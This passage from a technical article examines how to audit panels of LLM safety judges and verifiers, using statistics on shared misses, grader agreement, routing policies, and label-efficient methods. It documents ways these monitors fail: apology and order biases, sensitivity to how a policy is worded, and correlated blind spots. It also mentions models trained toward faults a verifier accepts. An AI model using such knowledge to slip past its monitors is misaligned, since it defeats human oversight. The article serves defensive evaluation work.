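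JuryProbe's rule of checking every acceptance would then need 9,312 checks to catch at most six harmful outputs. Even with a perfect verifier, this is justified only if preventing one false accept is worth more than about 1,550 checks. That may be true of a dangerous medication order, but not of a rude reply.

Checking the flagged outputs takes less work, but the verifier may release harmful ones. Suppose again that avoiding a false reject is worth two checks. Checking all 688 flagged outputs could release 594 harmless ones. If the verifier misses 5% of the 94 harmful ones, it adds almost five false accepts to the existing six. The checks are then worthwhile only if avoiding a false accept is worth less than about 106 checks. When violations are rare, it is therefore important to find the kinds of output for which checks help most. Rare violations also make the miss rates hard to measure,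 because a random sample contains few harmful outputs.

### How evaluators check their graders

When violations are rare, a high agreement rate between graders can also hide disagreement about which responses are violations. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model graded responses for unsafe compliance, and GPT-4o graded 250 of them again. The two agreed on 95.2%, mostly because both passed nearly everything. Each flagged about 20 responses, but they disagreed on 12, so they flagged only about 14 in common. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67. Claude agreed more closely with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses that included extra unsafe ones.

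A sample with too many harmful outputs has the opposite problem. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a language model to rate harm in simulated counselling sessions. The model agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. It caught over 90% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful. Since the sample came from harmful categories, we can't tell much from these results about how often the model would flag a good counsellor.

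Developers rely on model graders too. For the refusal tests in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI used "another model" to grade whether Grok had correctly refused harmful requests. Readers need the grader's name and its error rates on labelled responses to judge whether it shares Grok's blind spots.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for safety, compared models that rate the severity of an AI system's behaviour. Anthropic's models gave very similar ratings, so a second one might add little to a panel. Apollo's reference ratings came from a review process that used several models, so Apollo warns against treating those ratings as the absolute truth. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises evaluators to test a grader on the specific task before relying on it.

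### Choosing judges for each kind of case

Zhu and colleagues use such a test to decide which judges to call. They begin with an audit set of responses that people have labelled. For each pattern of verdicts, they estimate the probability that a response is unsafe. If one judge rates ten audit responses safe, another rates the same ten unsafe, and people labelled seven of them unsafe, the estimate for that pattern is 0.7.

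They measure a panel's risk by its average squared error:

risk = average of (label − estimate)²

The label is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. If a panel estimates 0.7, an unsafe response adds 0.09 and a safe one adds 0.49. A confident mistake counts much more than a hesitant one. A panel that always estimated 0.5 would have a risk of 0.25.

The value of another judge is how much it lowers the existing panel's risk. By this measure, each judge has one or more of three roles. A copy lowers the risk by almost nothing, either overall or on any kind of case, so the policy drops it. Even an accurate judge is a copy if the panel already supplies the same information. A complement lowers the overall risk by more than a set threshold, here 0.005, so the policy calls it for every response. A specialist lowers the risk by more than the threshold on one kind of case, so the policy calls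 it only for those cases.

For example, a judge might lower the risk from 0.20 to 0.16 on a kind of case that makes up a tenth of all responses, and change nothing elsewhere. Its overall gain of 0.004 is too small for it to qualify as a complement, but its gain of 0.04 on that kind of case makes it a specialist.

The method starts with no judges, adds the one with the largest gain, and continues until no remaining judge's gain clears the threshold. It then does the same for each kind of case. It can miss judges that help only in combination. In three of ten repetitions on safety data, a pair of judges cleared the threshold after every remaining judge had failed to clear it alone.

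A routing policy can use only information available before it calls the specialist. That includes a safety classifier's output if the operator runs the classifier first. Human labels can show during the audit where a judge helps, but they can't be used to route new responses, because nobody has labelled those yet, and if someone had, the operator wouldn't need a judge.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 298 responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for safety, with six small open judges and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A stored verdict from GPT-4 determined the route. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

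| Policy | Risk | Accuracy | Judge calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.1183 | 83.5% | 1 |
| Selected panel without specialists | 0.1199 | 82.6% | 1.90 |
| Selected panel with specialists | 0.1094 | 85.3% | 2.29 |
| All seven judges, one estimate per pattern | 0.1291 | 84.1% | 7 |
| All seven judges, combined by regression | 0.1069 | 84.5% | 7 |

The routed policy had almost as low a risk as the regression and used a third as many calls. The two seven-judge policies used the same verdicts, so their results differ because of how they combined those verdicts. Seven yes-or-no verdicts can form 128 patterns, and there were only about 149 labelled responses for estimating them. The 0.1291 result therefore reflects a shortage of labels and doesn't show that seven judges provide less information than one.

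Copies of a judge can increase risk when a voting rule treats them as independent. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge, the risk of a rule that weights judges by their estimated reliability rose from 0.138 to 0.159. The routed policy ignored the copies, and its risk didn't change.

The evidence for the specialists is weak. The 95% intervals for the routed policy (0.099 to 0.120) and the best single judge (0.108 to 0.129) overlap, and the difference in accuracy is about three responses out of 149. Each judge's gain was measured on about 75 responses. If a new judge moves the estimate for a single unsafe response from 0.2 to 0.8, the average error falls by 0.008, which is more than the threshold, so chance can easily decide which judges join the panel. In at least four of the ten splits, the policy chose no specialist, and no specialist had the same role in more than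 four. Zhu and colleagues advise operators to collect more labels before relying on such a route.

The 2.29 calls per response also don't include the GPT-4 classifier. An operator who had to run it would make at least 3.29. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's verdict, which the single judge didn't have.

Squared error also penalizes missed harms and false alarms equally. An operator could weight false accepts more heavily by applying Kiyani and colleagues' thresholds to the estimated probabilities. But when one false accept counts as much as 1,000 checks, the policy has to distinguish a 0.05% chance of harm from a 0.2% chance, and a few hundred labels are too few to estimate probabilities that precisely.

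### Superficial signs of safety

Safety judges also respond to features unrelated to safety. Models often refuse harmful requests with an apology, so judges may learn to associate apologies with safe responses. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges for this and similar associations, using 2,303 pairs of responses.

In one test, the judges compared each response with a copy that was identical except for an added apologetic opening. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. That figure overstates the problem, because the judge had no other difference to consider. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding an apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

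Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then formed a panel of three judges, chosen partly because two favoured the response shown first and one favoured the response shown second. The panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, though apologies and order still affected it. They had measured the judges' biases on the same data they used to test the panel, so it might do less well on new responses. The panel agreed with human annotators 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge.

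A panel can cancel out a bias only if its members lean in different directions. Order bias varied in direction among the 11 judges, but apologies moved ten towards the responses that contained them, some only slightly, and one away. A majority vote among such judges will usually keep the bias. All the judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study measured preferences between two responses, so it doesn't show how often a panel would accept a harmful response because of an apology.

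### Rewording the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had judges read records of agents' actions and decide whether each run was safe under a written policy. The researchers kept the records the same but changed the policy's sentence structure, its vocabulary or the position of its exceptions. Three annotators had to agree that each new version preserved the policy's meaning, including what it prohibited and how much risk it allowed.

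Judges sometimes change their verdicts when given the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate of these changes from the rate they saw after rewording. They also compared a strict version of the policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Changed from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
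| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect of any rewording for three of the five judges, adding 9.1 points for DeepSeek. For every judge, changing the policy from strict to lenient altered at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' own conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on a rerun.

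Different judges also tended to change their verdicts on different runs. For any two judges, both changed on less than 20% of the runs where at least one did. This suggests that a majority vote could correct many of the errors caused by wording. It doesn't show that the judges are fully independent, because independent changes this rare would overlap by much less than 20%.

### Errors that come from the rubric

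A vote can't correct an error that the policy causes. When Weng and colleagues replaced the strict policy with the lenient one, the five judges changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. If DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini judged the same 200 runs, both must have changed their verdicts from unsafe to safe on at least 63 of them.

The researchers made the policy lenient on purpose, but a careless drafter could do the same by accident. Suppose an organisation wants to block every violation, but its policy mentions only "clear and significant" ones. Judges that follow the policy will accept minor violations, and so will a verifier that reads it, even with a complete record of what happened. The panel and the verifier then share a blind spot that comes from the policy, so choosing models from different companies won't remove it.

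A missing category can have the same effect. OpenAI's moderation classifier, one of the eight evaluators that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tested, has no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 responses that the human annotator labelled harmful, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier with different criteria, missed only three of the 48, though it flagged 20 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Adding it as a second check would catch most of the harmful responses that OpenAI's classifier missed.

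In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, all the judges used identical criteria to grade the quality of writing and dialogue. On all seven test sets with ordered grades, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of the seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people did. The shared rubric could explain this pattern, because the judges read the researchers' versions of the instructions while the people had worked from each benchmark's originals. Similar training could also produce the pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Giving some of the judges an independently written rubric would help separate them.

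An operator can't use error correlations to find a rubric error if the labels come from the same rubric. If a policy omits misinformation, people who label a calibration probe under that policy will mark misinformation as safe, and the judges' false accepts will look like correct verdicts. To find such errors, the operator needs some labels from people who know what harm the policy is meant to prevent and who judge the outputs without reading the policy.

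## How to check whether the verifier is independent

The third premise holds if the verifier misses the panel's false accepts no more often than it misses other wrong outputs. An operator can test this by running the panel and the verifier on the same wrong outputs and counting the ones they both miss. The counting is easier than finding enough wrong outputs of the right kind and labeling them without relying on either component.

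### Collecting the errors

Most of the audit set should be errors that the governed model made in ordinary use, because those are the ones the verifier has to catch. The operator should therefore draw a random sample of the model's outputs before the panel or the verifier filters them, and find the wrong ones.

A random sample contains few errors if the model is usually right. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 2,000 outputs contain about 100 errors, and a rare but serious fault, such as a tenfold medication dose, may not appear. The operator can add such faults by changing one detail in a correct output. These planted errors are easy to label because the operator already knows what is wrong. But they may be easier to spot than natural errors, so the operator should report results for the two sets separately.

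### Labelling them

The people who label the outputs have to use a method that neither the panel nor the verifier uses. If the verifier searches the web, the labelers should work from primary documents. If the verifier runs some of a program's tests, the labelers should run all of them and also read the program for faults that no test covers. They should not see the panel's or the verifier's verdicts.

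Jin and colleagues kept these steps apart in their study of medical images. They froze the verifiers' verdicts before a text-only judge compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer. The judge did not see the image, the verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer. An expert checked 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 98, but with a sample of that size the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%.

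Correct outputs mislabelled as wrong can look like shared misses, and when wrong outputs are rare, even a 2% error rate in the labels can create more false shared misses than there are real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the labellers mark 2% of the correct ones, or 19, as wrong. The panel and the verifier will probably both accept most of those 19. If the panel misses 20% of wrong outputs and the verifier independently misses 5%, the expected number of real shared misses is 0.5.

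A second person should review every apparent shared miss, along with a random sample of the outputs that both components accepted and the first labeller called correct. Reviewing only the apparent shared misses would bias the audit in the verifier's favour, because the review could remove shared misses but never add any.

### Counting shared misses

Every judge and the verifier should give a verdict on every output in the audit, including those that the routed policy would not have sent to the verifier. The operator should keep each judge's verdict so that the same data can be used to test other routing rules. The operator should also keep the evidence the verifier retrieved, to show whether the verifier failed to find the right evidence or misread it.

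Suppose the audit has 300 wrong outputs, which the operator has sorted into easy and hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Panel misses | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Verifier misses | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Both miss, expected if independent within each level | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Both miss, observed | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The verifier misses 8% of all wrong outputs (24 of 300) but 27% of the panel's false accepts (16 of 60), so the third premise is false here. An operator who multiplied the overall miss rates would expect about 5 shared misses, but there are 16.

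A permutation test can show whether difficulty explains the excess. It shuffles the verifier's misses among the easy outputs and, separately, among the hard ones, then counts the shared misses after each shuffle. The shuffles average 10.2 shared misses, and only about 0.5% of them produce 16 or more. Difficulty therefore accounts for about half of the excess over 5. The rest probably comes from something else the components share, though it could come from differences in difficulty within the two levels.

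The operator should base the difficulty levels on something other than the panel's or the verifier's own results, such as how often human labellers disagree or the type of task. Jin and colleagues had three language models sort 5,338 questions into seven types, such as spatial reasoning and disease classification, using only the wording of each question. At least two of the models agreed on 91.4% of the questions. A few broad levels are better than many narrow ones, because shuffling three or four outputs within a level changes very little.

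### Testing for the governed model's blind spots

The verifier may also share blind spots with the governed model, and the comparison with the panel doesn't reveal them. The crossed design that Jin and colleagues used to study how models judge their own errors works for any verifier. The operator collects wrong answers from the governed model and at least one other model, preferably to the same questions, and has the verifier judge them all without labels showing which model wrote each one.

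Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of the governed model's errors and 25% of the other model's. The governed model's errors may be more convincing, so a second verifier from a different family should judge the same answers. If the second verifier accepts 38% and 24%, the governed model's errors are more convincing to both verifiers. If it accepts 26% and 24%, the first verifier is particularly prone to accepting the governed model's errors.

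Two verifiers from different families can still share a blind spot with the governed model. The second verifier would then also accept more of the governed model's errors, and an operator relying on the comparison would wrongly attribute the shared weakness to convincing errors. The operator should therefore also check the verifier's plain miss rate on those errors.

### How many errors are enough

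Zhou and Lin tested 190 false SciFact claims with trusted references and found none that all three judges accepted. At 95% confidence, this rules out only shared-error rates above about 1.6%, because at a true rate of 1.6%, a sample of 190 would still contain no such claim about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, no misses in *n* trials rules out rates above about 3/*n*.

| Highest miss rate the operator will tolerate | Wrong outputs needed, with no misses among them |
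|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The relevant trials for the third premise are the panel's false accepts, which are much rarer than wrong outputs. On SciFact the panel made only 40, and the verifier, given full abstracts, missed three of them (7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 20%). This result is much weaker evidence about the verifier than the zero in 190 seems to be.

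Collecting the panel's false accepts takes a lot of labeling. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the panel accepts 20% of those, only one output in 100 is a false accept. An operator who wants 59 of them has to label about 5,900 random outputs.

Detecting overlap can take fewer wrong outputs if the overlap is large. Suppose the panel misses 20% of wrong outputs and the verifier misses 5%. For about an 80% chance of detecting the overlap with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs roughly 150 wrong outputs if phi is 0.3, 300 if it is 0.2 and 900 if it is 0.1. A test stratified by difficulty needs more. Even a phi of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate of shared misses, so a small audit that finds no significant overlap is weak evidence of independence.

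The own-error test needs samples of a similar size. The smallest effect Jin and colleagues found multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.32, which would raise a 20% miss rate to about 37%. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 110 errors from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the miss rate rose only to 30%, the test would need about 290 from each. Comparing two verifiers requires even more errors.

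### When new kinds of fault appear

An audit covers only the kinds of fault in its sample, and deployment may bring others. Zhou and Lin tested how large a new audit must be to detect such a change. They started with the self-contradictory claims, for which JuryProbe had relied on the panel alone, and replaced some of the false ones with false Number, Entity or SciFact claims. They then ran a new labelled audit with 25, 50 or 95 false claims. The table shows how many of ten splits JuryProbe flagged, and how many false claims the panel accepted if nobody repeated the audit.

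| False claims replaced | Audit of 25 | Audit of 50 | Audit of 95 | False claims accepted without a new audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 10%, by Number | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5.4% |
| 10%, by SciFact | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 10%, by Entity | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.1% |
| All, by Number | 8 | 10 | 10 | 42.9% |
| All, by Entity | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11.1% |

Most of the difference between Number and Entity comes from how often all three judges accept the same false claim. JuryProbe can flag a panel only if this happens at least once in the audit, because otherwise the lift is zero. The judges unanimously accept 19.3% of false Number claims, so when these make up a tenth of the false claims, about 1.9% of the audit's items are unanimous misses. The chance of drawing at least one is 39% with 25 items, 62% with 50 and 84% with 95. The judges unanimously accept only 3% of false Entity claims, so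 the corresponding chances are 7%, 14% and 25%.

The audit sizes count only false claims, so if one output in 20 is wrong, finding 95 wrong ones in ordinary traffic means labelling about 1,900 outputs. An operator who plants the errors avoids most of that work but has to guess which new kinds of fault to plant. The experiment tests only whether the judges miss the same faults. A verifier that misses fewer faults than the panel would need a larger audit.

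The way an output was produced can change a verifier's accuracy. In their survey of robot checks, Wan and colleagues describe a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and simulated video of the same tasks. The verifier's developers attributed the gap to flaws in the simulated video.

Training the governed model on the verifier's verdicts is another reason to repeat the audit, because it steers the model towards faults that the verifier accepts. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the model before and after training with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain. The check fails if the panel shares the training verifier's blind spots, because the panel will then confirm gains that aren't real.

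### What routed outputs leave out

Labeling only the outputs that the policy has already sent to the verifier, instead of running a separate audit, can give misleading results because those outputs are a selected group. Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification bias. It arises in medicine when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

Suppose a policy sends only split votes to the verifier and handles 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong.

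| What happened | Outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Panel rejected unanimously | 1,000 | 400 |
| Panel accepted unanimously | 7,000 | 40 |
| Panel split, verifier accepted | 1,800 | 10 |
| Panel split, verifier rejected | 200 | 50 |

An operator who labels all 2,000 split votes finds 60 wrong outputs, 10 of which the verifier accepted. But the policy accepted 50 wrong outputs in total. The judges approved the other 40 unanimously, so those outputs were never sent to the verifier or labelled.

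If the verifier receives everything the panel accepts, the routed outputs include every false accept. Labelling a random sample of the routed outputs lets the operator estimate the verifier's miss rate on the panel's false accepts, which is needed to estimate the risk. But if that rate is 25%, the routed outputs can't show why. The verifier might miss 25% of all wrong outputs, in which case the operator needs a better verifier. Or it might miss almost none of the faults that the panel catches, in which case the operator needs a verifier whose blind spots differ from the panel's. The operator can only distinguish these cases by running the verifier on outputs that the panel rejected.

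The operator can remedy this with a random audit that draws from every row of the table, including the rejections and the unrouted acceptances. People label each sampled output, and the verifier checks it whether or not the policy would have sent it. The operator then weights each result by the inverse of the sampling rate, as Kiyani and colleagues do for their random checks of confident acceptances. Those checks can't replace the audit because they use the verifier's verdict as the truth.

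These estimates can be very uncertain. A one-in-ten sample of the 7,000 unanimous acceptances would contain about four wrong outputs. Finding four would give an estimate of 40 wrong outputs in the whole group, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 102. The operator can sample this group more heavily and reduce its weight accordingly. Sampling rates can differ between groups as long as the operator records them and none is zero.

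### Methods that need fewer labels

Labels are the main cost of an audit, so researchers have looked for other evidence of dependence. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, use existing benchmarks, where the answers are already known. They measure whether two models fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions predicts. The share of other models that get a question wrong gives its difficulty, *d*, and from this they estimate each model's chance of failing, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Their first index is the average over all questions of

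(1 − *d*) × (*F* − *p*₁*p*₂)

where *F* is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − *d* gives more weight to shared failures on easy questions, which are more surprising. A second index, for multiple-choice questions, measures how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option, after allowing for how tempting each option is to other models.

They calculated both indices for 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. On a separate set of law and business questions, judges' approvals tended to be less reliable for models that resembled the judge. Either index had a correlation of about 0.51 with this loss of reliability, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary correlation between the models' answers. On 500 maths problems, the correlation for the indices was about 0.45.

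That result is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it seems, because the outcome measure depends on the accuracy of the model being judged. Kuai and colleagues compare the share of approved answers that are correct for one model with the share for all models. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. About 98% of its approvals are correct for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 82% for a model that is right half the time. The judge would look biased towards the weaker model even though it accepts the same share of wrong answers from both. Weaker models also fail more often, which leaves more room for shared failures. The reported correlations don't control for accuracy.

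The indices also count a blind spot shared by every model as question difficulty. If all 18 models give the same wrong answer, *d* is 1 and the question contributes nothing. The indices can still help an operator choose between candidate verifiers before a full audit. But they added little when Kuai and colleagues used them to weight the votes of three judges. Majority voting was right 84.7% of the time, weighting by accuracy 88.1%, and weighting by accuracy and the indices 88.2%.

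Han estimates how much a verifier's repeated checks overlap from only two checks per error. If *m*₁ is the share of checks that accept a wrong output and *m*₂ is the share of wrong outputs that pass both checks, the correlation is

(*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

Suppose the verifier checks each of the governed model's errors twice, accepting 30% of them on an average check and 15.3% both times. The correlation between the two checks is then (0.153 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70), or 0.3. In a simulation with 4,000 errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two checks per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates.

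The operator can use the estimate to decide whether running the same verifier again is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the verifier overlaps with the panel or why the same errors keep getting through. It also can't separate errors that always pass from those that nearly always do. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same share 97% of the time. With five checks per error, the data for the two were almost the same, and the difference was clear only with 50. If half of the outputs are wrong, repeated checks can never make the first verifier's accepted outputs more than 91% correct, while the second has no such limit. Both simulations need labelled errors, and Han has not yet tested the method on a real verifier.

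Tests on model weights need no labelled outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a test of whether two models started from the same random weights. The hidden units in a network have no natural order, so models that started separately shouldn't have similar units in the same positions, whereas a fine-tuned copy largely keeps the original's order. The test pairs the most similar units in the two models and measures how closely their positions match. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, it identified all 69 that had a common origin. A second test, which also works across different architectures, traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to those of Llama 3.1-8B.

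If the test finds that the two models are not independent, the operator has a good reason to look for another verifier. A negative result is very weak evidence about blind spots, because the definition of independence covers only the starting weights. Two models that started separately count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned from the other's outputs. The test also requires both models' weights, which the developers of closed models don't release.

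Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, look for errors by measuring a second model's surprise at the first one's answer. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, a wrong answer got a higher surprise score than a correct one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing.

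The signal disappears when the second model shares the first one's mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing, although Mistral's own uncertainty scored about 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to the models having similar gaps in knowledge or nearly equal accuracy. Disagreement can therefore help an operator find errors to label, but agreement can't show that the models are independent. An audit that uses disagreement should also sample outputs on which the models agree, since any shared blind spots will be among those outputs.

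Latent-class models, such as the Dawid–Skene method, estimate every component's error rates from the verdicts alone. Three accept-or-reject checks can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of seven determine the eighth. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of outputs that are wrong and two error rates for each check. It can usually solve for all seven if the checks err independently of one another, both on correct outputs and on wrong ones. Adding even one unknown for correlated errors leaves eight unknowns and only seven frequencies, so many different sets of values fit the data equally well.

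The usual latent-class model assumes the independence that the operator wants to test. With more checks, or with groups of outputs that have different error rates, the model can allow for some kinds of dependence, but the operator still has to assume which kinds are possible.

### When the labels share the blind spot

The labels can have the same blind spot that the audit is looking for. In Zhou and Lin's data, for example, the panel unanimously accepted 58 of the 300 false Number claims. GPT-4o, judging the same claims from memory, missed 86 of the 300, and the reported rates imply that these included 24 of the 58. If Zhou and Lin had used GPT-4o to label the claims, they would have recorded those 24 false accepts as correct.

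The paper's main lift figures exclude the claims that GPT-4o missed, so they leave out the false claims that all four models accept. Those are the most widely shared blind spots in the data, and an operator who wants to know the risk should therefore use the full set of claims.

People make labelling errors too. Wan and colleagues found that studies of robot verifiers report the error rate of the human reference far less often than the verifier's agreement with it. A second team of labellers can reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose one team finds 30 wrong outputs in a sample, another finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. If the teams work independently, the total is probably about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain undetected. But if both teams overlook the same kind of fault, the real total is higher, and we can't tell this from their counts.

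This regress has no complete solution, because an audit can measure independence only relative to its labels. The operator can make it less likely that the verifier and the labels share an error by using labels that depend on different things. A planted error is known from the change that created it, a medication error may show up in a later laboratory result, and a wrong delivery date becomes obvious when the parcel arrives. A blind spot in the verifier would stay hidden only if it affected all of these labels.

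To reduce the number of human labels needed, some evaluation methods take a model judge's verdicts on many outputs and correct them with a smaller set of true labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of true labels needed to estimate that model's accuracy by more than half.

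The limit follows from how strongly the judge's verdicts can correlate with the true labels. If that correlation is φ, the best correction needs a fraction 1 − φ² of the original labels, even with unlimited verdicts. Suppose the governed model is right on 90 of 100 outputs and the judge also gives 90 correct verdicts. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong outputs and makes its ten mistakes by rejecting correct ones. Even then, φ² is 0.44, so an estimate that would have needed 1,000 true labels still needs about 560.

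An audit of the verifier will usually save fewer labels than this, because its purpose is to find wrong outputs that the panel and the verifier both accepted, and an extra judge helps only if it can recognise them. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 with the true labels on the outputs that both accepted, the audit needs 9% fewer labels. If the judge shares the blind spot completely, there is no saving.
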